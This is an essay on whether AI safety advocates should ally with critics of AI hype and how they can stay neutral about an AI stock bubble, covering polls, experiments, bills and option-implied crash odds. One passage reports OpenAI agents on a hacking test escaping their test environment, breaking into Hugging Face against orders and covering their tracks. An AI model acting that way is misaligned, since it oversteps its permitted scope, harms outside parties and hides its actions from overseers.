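The results of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI had stalled, which weakens the critics' doubts that it is as powerful as the warnings imply. Critics have a stronger case when they ask for details, because a regulator can do little with a warning that lacks them. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (2026), Zitron quotes *Fortune* journalist Emily Forlini, who pointed out that Coxon had named no project that Anthropic should shut down, proposed no law and published no internal messages.

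The Hugging Face break-in shows how people can agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about the danger. Phillips emphasizes that OpenAI's agents left their test environment and went onto the internet after the company told them not to, then tried to cover their tracks. Zitron emphasizes that the agents were taking a test of 869 hacking challenges, and objects to describing badly programmed software as if it had plans of its own. Both descriptions can be accurate, since OpenAI set its agents a hacking task and they hacked a company that was not part of it. Advocates see a small example of the loss of control they fear, while Zitron sees a reason to blame OpenAI. A law that made OpenAI liable for the break-in would satisfy both.

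The claim that warnings raise the value of AI companies is plausible but untested. Investors who hear that AI could destroy humanity may conclude that it is capable enough to do a lot of office work, but they may also worry about bans and lawsuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $1 trillion. Warnings convince investors that its technology is worth 5% more, but also that there is a 10% chance of new laws that would halve the company's value. The company would then be worth $997.5 billion, slightly less than before. Reuters listed fear of regulation among the reasons AI shares fell in November, so such fear can lower share prices.

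### Alexander on who gives the warnings

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers three versions of the claim about motives. In these versions, companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. He considers all three clearly false.

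He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also lists people who gave up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

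This is good evidence against a marketing plot, since most of these people have nothing to sell. Alexander says that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, which makes him a weaker example. More importantly, a sincere, widespread belief can still be wrong. AI researchers also gain prestige and funding when people think their field is important, even if they own no shares in AI companies.

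Alexander's second argument is that the heads of AI companies were worried about AI before they had companies. In 2013, before he worked in technology, Dario Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI developers form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, which suggests that Brockman did not see warnings about AI as a sales technique.

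These dates show that Amodei did not invent his fears to promote Anthropic, but the company may still use them for promotion. The MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories included safety advocates and critics of AI hype, accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation in much that way. An advocate can therefore accept part of the critics' case, namely that a company may exploit a real danger to make itself look responsible.

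Some critics blame the industry for the extinction story without accusing anyone of lying. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story on the public by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the industry now seems to believe the story too, so Alexander's evidence of sincerity does not rebut him. But Ball also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they can hardly have created the story, even if they have since spread it to a much larger audience.

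Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The strongest support is how politicians have responded to the warnings. A large company might welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, but it is much harder to see why it would want senators to propose banning its most ambitious product.

### Phillips on hype and danger together

Leigh Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* the day after Seymour, tries to persuade the left both that AI companies exaggerate and that AI is dangerous. He understands the suspicion, since Silicon Valley recently oversold cryptocurrencies and the metaverse, and many predicted disasters never came. But he points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf, so people have to look at the evidence behind each new alarm.

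A warning can be true even if somebody profits from it. A company that sells smoke alarms has a reason to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is still real. Phillips lists people and institutions with less to gain, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

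However, Bailey's warning about banks does little to show that AI could kill everyone. Phillips partly concedes this, saying that readers can think advanced AI is much more dangerous than the critics admit without finding extinction especially plausible. A skeptic who hears his argument should go from thinking "this is all marketing" to thinking "some of this needs investigating". That is enough to support many laws, but not a permanent ban on superintelligence.

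Jones uses the same fable against the people who raise the alarm. He thinks years of failed predictions and suspiciously round percentages have left the public unable to recognize a real threat. Phillips puts more of the blame on the listeners than Jones does, but they would give a safety group similar advice: publish the evidence and be careful with numbers nobody can check.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

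The third claim in the criti-hype argument is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
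|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

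The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third.

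One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results would probably have looked significant by chance, and this one just missed the usual threshold after they corrected for that. In the larger third study, the rating rose slightly. The experiments therefore count against a strong distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

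*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post from the safety side, treats the finding as a refutation of the critics. It fairly points out that Hoes was unlikely to be looking for a result that helped safety advocates, since she had dismissed extinction as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. But the experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers divide up their pages or how Congress spends its time. A Senate committee hearing on superintelligence takes up time that could have gone to one on deepfakes, even if the members worry about both.

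In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction. This suggests that the critics' issues have a wider appeal than the advocates' own. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly find that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. A safety group that wants a mass movement therefore has a practical reason to work with people who already campaign on those subjects.

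### Agreeing on a demand or on a premise

Two groups can ally on a demand, supporting the same law for different reasons, or on a premise, making the same claim about the world. A safety advocate and a skeptic who both ask Congress to limit data centers are allied on a demand. If they jointly announce that AI is worthless and that AI stocks will collapse, they are allied on a premise that the advocate probably does not believe.

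The journalist Paris Marx supports Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a moratorium on new data centers but rejects his reasons for it. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) calls a moratorium "essential" because data centers raise electricity bills and strain water supplies. Marx thinks Sanders has fallen for the industry's exaggerations about jobs and human extinction.

Scherer, by contrast, wants agreement on a premise as well as action against AI's present harms. He asks policymakers to reject the story behind the bubble, because he thinks anyone who accepts it will debate AI on the industry's terms. Advocates could agree with his narrower claim that a technology can be revolutionary and still cause a bubble, as railroads did in the 1870s, when investors paid for far more track than anyone could use. An advocate who thinks AI shares are overpriced can honestly say so alongside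 him, but cannot agree with him that warnings of imminent transformation have no merit.

At least four demands could attract both sides.

| Demand | Why a safety advocate might want it | Why a critic of hype might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new data centers | Less computing power for training dangerous systems | Lower electricity bills, less noise and pollution |
| Liability for harm | A reason to test models before releasing them | Compensation for victims of chatbots and hacking |
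| Disclosure | Early warning of dangerous abilities and accidents | Evidence of copied work, bias and hidden debts |
| No bailout | No public money to restart a race that a crash has slowed | No rescue of billionaires by taxpayers |

Even policies that both groups support can divide them once somebody drafts a bill. The data center bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. If Congress then passed strict rules on electricity prices and deepfakes, Marx might be satisfied, while a safety advocate would say the main danger remained. Advocates who want a lasting limit should settle the conditions for lifting it before the campaign begins.

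Scherer points out that bailouts can be hard to recognize, which makes them harder to oppose. He borrows a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as the rescue of the banks in 2008, and covert ones, in which the government bends its usual rules. For example, regulators might let a giant company buy a failing competitor, as they did when they let struggling airlines merge. If Microsoft bought a bankrupt OpenAI, Scherer would object to the monopoly. Some safety advocates would object because the AI race would continue, but others might prefer a few large developers that a government can easily watch.

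Other demands would split the two sides immediately. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to support a ban on it, an international treaty to prevent it, or public money for research on controlling it. Safety groups, in turn, would gain little from campaigning to persuade schools that chatbots are useless.

Advocates who join others in making a demand also have to be honest about their own reasons. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* supports opposition to data centers as a starting point, but notes that heating buildings causes 10% of the world's carbon emissions, far more than AI's energy use does. An advocate who cares about extinction but tells a town meeting that a data center will ruin the climate is using someone else's argument to win a vote. That advocate could instead say, "My neighbors are worried about their electricity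 bills. I'm here because of what the company will build inside."

### Bernie Sanders between the two sides

Sanders has tried harder than any other senator to bring the two sets of concerns together. In an essay on his office's website, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he asks how the country can "rush forward" when AI is raising electricity bills and using scarce water, and when scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He doesn't choose between these concerns or claim that one causes the other.

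His bills follow the same approach. In December 2025, he became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new AI data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reports that the bill he introduced the following March was partly meant to slow AI itself. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, a pause on advanced AI research until the country has strict safety rules, and international treaties modeled on those for nuclear and biological weapons. Neither bill has become law.

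Scherer complains that Sanders has accepted the industry's story. In the autumn of 2025, Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The number came mainly from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to analyze job descriptions. He later released a video in which he interviewed Claude about privacy, told the Senate that superintelligence could threaten humanity, and met Yudkowsky. Scherer suspects that Sanders saw a chance for an "alliance of convenience", since Yudkowsky also supports a moratorium on data centers.

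Scherer's complaint about the 97 million jobs is fair, because a chatbot's guess about which jobs chatbots can do is poor evidence. But Sanders is a counterexample to Scherer's larger point that people who accept the industry's premises end up with policies that suit the industry. Sanders believes AI will probably be the most transformative technology in history, and he has concluded that the government should ban its most advanced form and stop companies from building data centers.

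One of Sanders's proposals does depend on the premise. According to Marx, he wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, so that the public shares in the wealth. If there is a bubble and the government keeps the shares it takes, a crash could wipe out much of their value. Safety advocates have a different reason to hesitate. A government that owned half of Anthropic would lose money whenever it restricted the company, much as donors do when they fund the company's critics.

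Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez allied on a shared demand when they sponsored the data center bill, even though they disagree about what AI is, at least in Marx's account. Marx contrasts Sanders with Ocasio-Cortez, who has focused on deepfakes, delusions that chatbots encourage, and the damage a crash would do.

### What advocates would gain

An alliance could bring in many more people. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll in which nearly 55% of Americans were "very concerned" about the financial threat of a bubble. Marx cites polls in which more than 70% oppose data centers near their homes. This opposition has already had results. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* reports that New York has passed a moratorium and that fourteen other states have considered restrictions.

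These numbers overstate the gain. Many people who worry about a bubble may already worry about AI's other dangers, so they would not be new supporters. Others worry about their pensions and might want the government to rescue AI companies in a crash. People who oppose a data center near their homes may be happy for a company to build it in another state, which would hardly slow AI development.

Advocates would probably gain more from better access to the left, where many people distrust AI companies but also distrust warnings of extinction. Phillips wants both labor unions and government regulators to put pressure on the companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that reducing them requires taking on the industry's concentrated power. A union that already distrusts technology executives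 may listen to either writer more readily than to a research group in Berkeley.

An alliance would also make it harder for companies to set their opponents against each other. Today a lobbyist can fight a safety bill by quoting left-wing academics who call the danger imaginary, and fight a bill on present harms by saying that serious people are worried about much bigger things. Neither argument works as well if both groups have signed a letter supporting the bill.

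### What it would cost

The two sides openly dislike each other. Scherer calls Yudkowsky an "AI doom-monger" and complains that his organization is "depressingly well-funded". Zitron doubts that Coxon cares about the people AI has already harmed. The forum post about the Hoes and Gilardi experiments calls Hoes's phrase about science fiction "beyond obnoxious", and Alexander has little patience for anyone who suspects a corporate plot. Campaigners can work with people they dislike, but the arguments will take time they could have spent on the bill.

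Mixed messages are a greater danger. If a safety advocate says at a press conference that AI may soon escape human control, and the next speaker calls it autocomplete, reporters will write about the disagreement. Supporters may also leave. A family that joined because a chatbot harmed their child may not want to appear in a campaign about superintelligence, and a researcher who left an AI company over extinction risk may not want to appear with people who call such warnings a scam.

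Advocates who form this alliance could also lose access to officials who take AI progress seriously. Officials who work on cybersecurity or biological weapons need accurate forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, and they are unlikely to keep seeking them from a group that has just endorsed the claim that language models don't work. A coalition that wins over four senators on the left but loses five who follow national security is further from passing its bill.

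These costs are much smaller if the allies share only a demand. A joint letter might read, "Congress should give no public money to failing AI companies, and should make all of them liable for the harm their systems cause." Scherer could sign it because he expects a crash, and a safety advocate could sign it because a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Neither would have to take back anything they had said. If the letter began, "Since AI has failed to deliver", the advocate would have to refuse to sign, or explain to the next official who asked for a briefing why their group had signed it.

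The risks also differ between groups. PauseAI depends on public support and has few confidential relationships with officials to lose, so it could gain a lot from campaigning with Pull the Plug, which already accepts that rogue AI is dangerous. METR's influence depends on people trusting its measurements of AI progress. It would risk that trust by appearing beside Bender and Hanna, and it has no mass membership through which it could organize their readers as voters.

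## What staying neutral would mean in practice

A safety group that stays neutral on whether AI is a bubble still has to decide what to tell a reporter who asks. It could decline to comment, say that a crash is possible, or explain why share prices are a poor measure of danger. It can also prepare for a crash without predicting one.

### Saying nothing

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht recommends deliberately choosing to do nothing. If a crash comes, experts who built their reputations on bold claims about investment and progress should "go into hiding a little bit" and return when people are ready to talk about AI again. He doesn't think everybody needs a strategy for turning every event to their advantage.

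Leicht expects public hedging before a crash to backfire, much as pedantic corrections would after one, because audiences never absorbed the details of the original forecasts. If an expert known for predicting superintelligence by 2027 explains that she meant only transformative AI, audiences will hear her backing away. Leicht also fears a spiral, because AI companies depend on officials for permits, contracts and lenient rules. If bubble talk makes officials doubtful, investors may conclude that this support won't last, and sell. An expert who hedges to protect herself from a crash would then be contributing slightly to one.

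An obvious objection to silence is that it looks evasive. If a group has testified to Congress three times in a year and then refuses to comment in the week that AI shares collapse, its opponents will supply their own explanation. A group that goes quiet also can't choose which news it misses. One that did so during the November sell-off would have said nothing about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It would also have struggled to decide when to start commenting again, because prices recovered and fell again within two weeks.

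Leicht's advice suits people who used investment figures as proof that AI matters. METR, which mostly publishes measurements of what AI can do, needs that advice much less. One reader of Todd's post thought campaigners for a pause had nothing to fear from a crash either, since they openly want AI companies to fail. Todd agreed that they could look good if the companies failed because of accidents the campaigners had warned about. But if AI had just stopped improving, people might ask why anyone had tried to slow down a useful and harmless product.

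A milder version of the policy seems better for most groups. They would publish nothing about share prices but answer if asked, so they would need an answer ready.

### Going on record that a crash is possible

Todd advised advocates in 2024 to say in advance that AI shares might crash. He also wanted to be more careful about hyping what AI would do in the short term, because hype makes the case for safety seem to depend on next year's products. A group that follows this advice would stop telling lawmakers that AI must be important because companies are spending so much on it. It would instead cite agents that have broken out of test environments, since a crash would not change that evidence.

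Todd and Leicht disagree less than they seem to. Leicht wrote a year after Todd, when bubble talk was widespread and new doubts could look like excuses. He also objects mainly to experts who reinterpret their forecasts of the technology, and someone can say that a share price could halve without doing that.

An advocate can state the chance of a crash without making a prediction by borrowing it from option prices. Options cost more when traders expect a share's price to swing widely, so their prices imply a yearly volatility, written σ. Assume that the price has no drift, meaning that its average expected value in a year is today's price, and that it follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Then

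chance of standing at half price or less after a year = N((ln 0.5 + σ²/2) / σ)

N(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below x, and ln 0.5 is about −0.693. Todd used a volatility of 60% for Nvidia, so the expression in the brackets is (−0.693 + 0.18) / 0.6 = −0.855, and the chance is about 20%. Todd's answer was 15%, which is roughly what the formula gives if the expected price rises by 10% over the year.

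The reader who arrived at 5% had looked up an option to sell Nvidia shares at $450, about half their price at the time. Its delta was 5%, which means the option's price would change by about five cents if the share price moved by a dollar. Traders often use delta as a rough estimate of the chance that an option will pay out. Another reader blamed the low figure on bad data from Yahoo, but treating delta as a probability is a better explanation.

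In the standard pricing model, ignoring interest, this option's delta equals the chance that it pays out multiplied by the ratio of the average final share price in those cases to today's price. The option pays only if the share has lost at least half its value, so that ratio is below one-half. A delta of 5% therefore implies a chance of more than 10%. The volatility the reader quoted for these options, about 50%, gives 13%, so the two sides were much closer than they thought.

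The formula gives a similar answer today. One-year options on Nvidia implied a volatility of 51.4% on November 20, according to Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Expected Move* (2026), which the formula converts to a chance of about 14%. An advocate could say, "On November 20, option prices implied about a one in seven chance that Nvidia's shares would be worth half as much or less a year later. I don't know whether that is too high or too low."

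The period has to match the options' expiry. On the same date, options expiring in 28 days implied a yearly volatility of 73.5%. Putting that number into the formula would give a 28% chance, although traders evidently expected the turmoil to fade. In calm markets, short-dated options make the chance look too low. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) gives a 30-day volatility of about 34% for April 2, which would make the chance only 3%.

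The advocate also has to say "a year later" rather than "within a year", because a share can fall by half in March and recover by November. Under the same assumptions, the chance that Nvidia falls to half its starting price or lower at some point during the year is about 25%.

The date matters because prices move fast. Nvidia's shares jumped about 32% when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive (Spivak, *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Soared. Is the Problem Really Solved?*, November 24, 2026). After the jump, the shares would have had to fall 62% to reach half their November 20 price, or about $64.

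"Roughly" is necessary too. Share prices make extreme moves more often than the formula assumes, so the true chance may be higher. But investors also pay extra for protection against a crash, which pushes the implied chance above what they expect. After Nvidia's losses this autumn, a fall by half would not be a freak event.

### Keeping share prices apart from danger

A probability tells people only that a crash might happen. They will also want to know what a crash would mean for the danger from AI, and a neutral group could answer with a statement like this:

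"We take no position on whether AI shares cost too much. That depends on which companies will make money, and we are not experts on that. We are worried because companies are building systems they may be unable to control, and some have already broken out of test environments. Rising share prices don't prove that this problem exists, and it would remain if they fell. Whatever happens to the market, Congress should require independent tests of the most powerful models before companies release them."

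A group can check whether such a statement is neutral by reading it on a good day and a bad day for the market. Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% on December 3, and AI shares fell sharply on December 4. This statement applies equally well on both days. A group that mentions share prices only when they support its warnings is not neutral.

The journalist Kelsey Piper set out the reasoning behind such a statement in August 2024, when people were asking whether generative AI was a bust. She advised policymakers and citizens to separate the question of whether investors' current bets will pay off from the question of where society is heading. In her view, the basic case for AI safety is older than ChatGPT. AI that reasons as well as people is probably possible and would be worth a lot of money, so companies will keep trying to build it, but nobody knows how to supervise it reliably.

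Piper expected many people to misunderstand this, because they had come to think of AI safety as the claim that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. If it didn't, she expected them to say "it turns out we didn't need AI safety". She thought the right response when a company fails to build a dangerous system it promised was "I'm glad we have a bit more time".

At least one safety group has since taken a public position on a crash without predicting one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes government bailouts of AI companies. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It does not claim that AI is a bubble, so its signatories could disagree about share prices.

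A hostile interviewer would probably ask the neutral group, "You've said for years that AI will change everything. If the money disappears, weren't you just part of the hype?" The speaker could reply, "Investors wanted profits, and it looks as if they won't get them. If you want to know whether AI is dangerous, look at what it can do." This reply is short enough to quote, but it's honest only if the speaker is willing to examine what AI can do. If the crash came because models had stopped improving, the speaker should add, "We were wrong about the speed." A speaker who used to cite investment as proof of AI's importance should admit the mistake, since the interviewer can probably quote the old claim.

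The interviewer could then ask, "Wouldn't you be delighted if these companies went bankrupt?" This is harder to answer because the model statement covers the group's beliefs about prices, not its staff's hopes. A spokesperson who dreads a crash can say no. One who privately welcomes a crash can't honestly say no, but could say, "I want them to slow down. I'd much rather Congress did it, because a crash would put people out of work and wouldn't make anyone test anything." The headline may still be unkind. If the spokesperson can't sincerely give either answer, the group is less neutral than it thought. The interviewer may also ask who funds the group, so the speaker should already have disclosed any AI holdings.

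### Laws to draft before a crash

Some people started preparing for a crash years ago. A 2024 forum question, *How are you preparing for the possibility of an AI bust?*, asked readers to describe their plans, setting aside whether a crash would happen. It asked whether people with careers in AI had something to fall back on, and how safety researchers and policy staff would change their work.

The most detailed plan for Congress is in Asad Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026), written for a policy center at Vanderbilt University. He argues that lawmakers act in a hurry after a crash and drop any reform that takes time to work out. He blames haste for the weaknesses of the Dodd-Frank Act. The largest American banks are bigger now than before 2008, and the government intervened when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, even though the bank was not designated as systemically important under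 the law.

Ramzanali therefore wants Congress to debate its response now. He would ban suppliers from buying stakes in their own customers if such deals helped cause the crash, prosecute fraud, and expand unemployment insurance. He would also separate the companies that develop AI models from those that own data centers, much as the Glass-Steagall rules of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Finally, he would create an agency to regulate AI and digital markets.

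Few of these proposals deal with catastrophe, since Ramzanali deliberately limits himself to the economic damage from overinvestment. Some could work against safety. He wants the government to turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud and to pay for useful AI research that companies stop funding. Cheap public computing could help safety researchers, but it could also help somebody train a more dangerous model. A safety group that wants to use his plan would have to add rules on what people may train there and a provision letting the new agency test models.

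Safety groups could also plan for a developer's bankruptcy. American bankruptcy courts normally try to get creditors as much money as possible. A developer's most valuable property may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A short law could require any buyer to protect the weights at least as well as the bankrupt company did, and let the government block a sale to a buyer that can't.

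### Conditions on a rescue

Requests for a rescue may come quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then retreated after a public outcry, according to Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. A few weeks later, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal could cause a recession, and that "we can't afford to go backwards."

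AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists help that the federal government already gives, including direct investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, and support for a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that would power Microsoft's data centers. If a rescue comes, it may just be more help of these kinds.

Ramzanali opposes bailouts, but says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the companies. Shares are a poor choice for safety, for the same reason that Sanders's proposed tax on AI stock is. A safety group could instead ask that the company give government testers access, spend a minimum amount on safety work, and accept a limit on the size of new training runs until it has repaid the money.

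The group could oppose any rescue and still publish these conditions in case Congress goes ahead with one. Safety rules might make a rescue easier for some lawmakers to support, so the group would have to make clear that it preferred no rescue.

### Money and safety teams

Safety groups also have to survive a crash. The group in the earlier example would lose $2.8 million of its $10 million budget in a crash, so it would need $5.6 million in reserve to get through two bad years without cuts. Building that reserve would take more than a decade if it saved 5% of its budget each year.

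Donors can solve the problem much faster by selling some shares now and putting the next two years' grants into cash or government bonds. They would miss any further gains on those shares, but the groups they fund could plan ahead. A group whose donors won't commit to this can at least decide which projects it would cut first before anyone panics.

Safety teams inside AI companies are harder to protect. Ramzanali expects companies in a slump to stop construction, fire workers and pause spending on cost centers, including research and development. Voluntary promises may not help much. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but later dissolved the team.

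A legal duty to test models would protect safety work better. If a developer must pass certain tests before it can sell a model, it needs people to run them even when money is short. But the developer might keep the testers and drop the researchers who work on problems that no law mentions yet. This is another reason for independent groups to build reserves, which they could use to hire some of those researchers after a crash.

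### Does preparing become hoping?

People who prepare for a crash can easily begin to look forward to it. Hendrix (2026) introduces an interview with Ramzanali in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* by saying that Ramzanali sees a crash as a "significant policy opportunity". Remmelt had bet money on one. Someone who spends a year drafting a bill that can pass only after a crash will probably feel some excitement when share prices fall.

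Preparing for a crash is different from hoping for one. A hospital that stores blood for a major accident would be happy if the blood were never needed. A safety group can apply a similar test by asking whether it would be content to see its bill become law without a crash. A group that asks Congress to pass the bill this year plainly would be, while one that holds the bill back until prices collapse is counting on other people's losses. In testimony to a Senate committee in June, West (2026) took the better approach and asked Congress to act before an economic crisis occurs.

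It also matters whom the preparations would help. Unemployment insurance and reserves for safety work reduce the harm of a crash, and a group that wanted the worst possible slump would have no reason to support the insurance. A plan that only makes use of public anger can succeed only if the crash harms people and makes them angry.

Public preparations can also spread the bubble narrative by accident. MacCarthy (2025) assumes in his title, *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, that there is a bubble and that it will burst. Ramzanali and Scherer also say there is a bubble. A neutral group can borrow their proposals, because rules on bailouts are useful even if a war or a jump in interest rates causes the crash. But it should write "if" rather than "when", and it could describe its bill as one for any year in which AI investment falls by a third.

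### When neutrality withholds a warning

Neutrality would be hard to defend if an advocate had good evidence of a bubble and kept quiet, since an early warning could keep some savers from losing money.

How much an advocate owes the public depends on what the advocate knows that others don't. Most safety researchers know no more about the fair price of Nvidia than any other newspaper reader. Savers have also already heard warnings of an AI crash from better sources, so a safety researcher who doesn't repeat them isn't withholding anything important. For example, *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August on an analysis by the bank's economists.

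A financial expert who also fears AI is in a different position. Suppose an accountant at a safety group finds in a neocloud's published accounts that most of its revenue comes from a customer it is secretly paying. She has the skill to judge the evidence, and few other people may have noticed it. She should publish the finding, show her calculations and disclose any financial interest she has, whether or not the finding helps the campaign against AI. Her employer can stay neutral on whether the whole industry is a bubble, since her finding concerns one company.

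Confidential evidence needs more care. A researcher testing a developer's models might see that large customers are canceling their contracts. If she told her friends to sell, she could break insider-trading law. If she told the press, she would break her agreement with the company, which might then stop allowing outside testing. Losing customers isn't a crime, so she would normally have to keep quiet. But if the company was telling investors that sales were growing, she could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has a program to protect whistleblowers.

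Safety researchers have expert knowledge of what AI can and can't do, and this may affect share prices. If METR found that the newest agents were no better than last year's, many investors would want to sell, though they might want to buy if it found that the agents had become twice as good. A neutral group should publish either result as soon as it is confident in it, and let investors decide what the shares are worth. Holding back a disappointing result to avoid feeding talk of a bubble would help the companies, just as holding back an impressive one would help investors who are betting against them.
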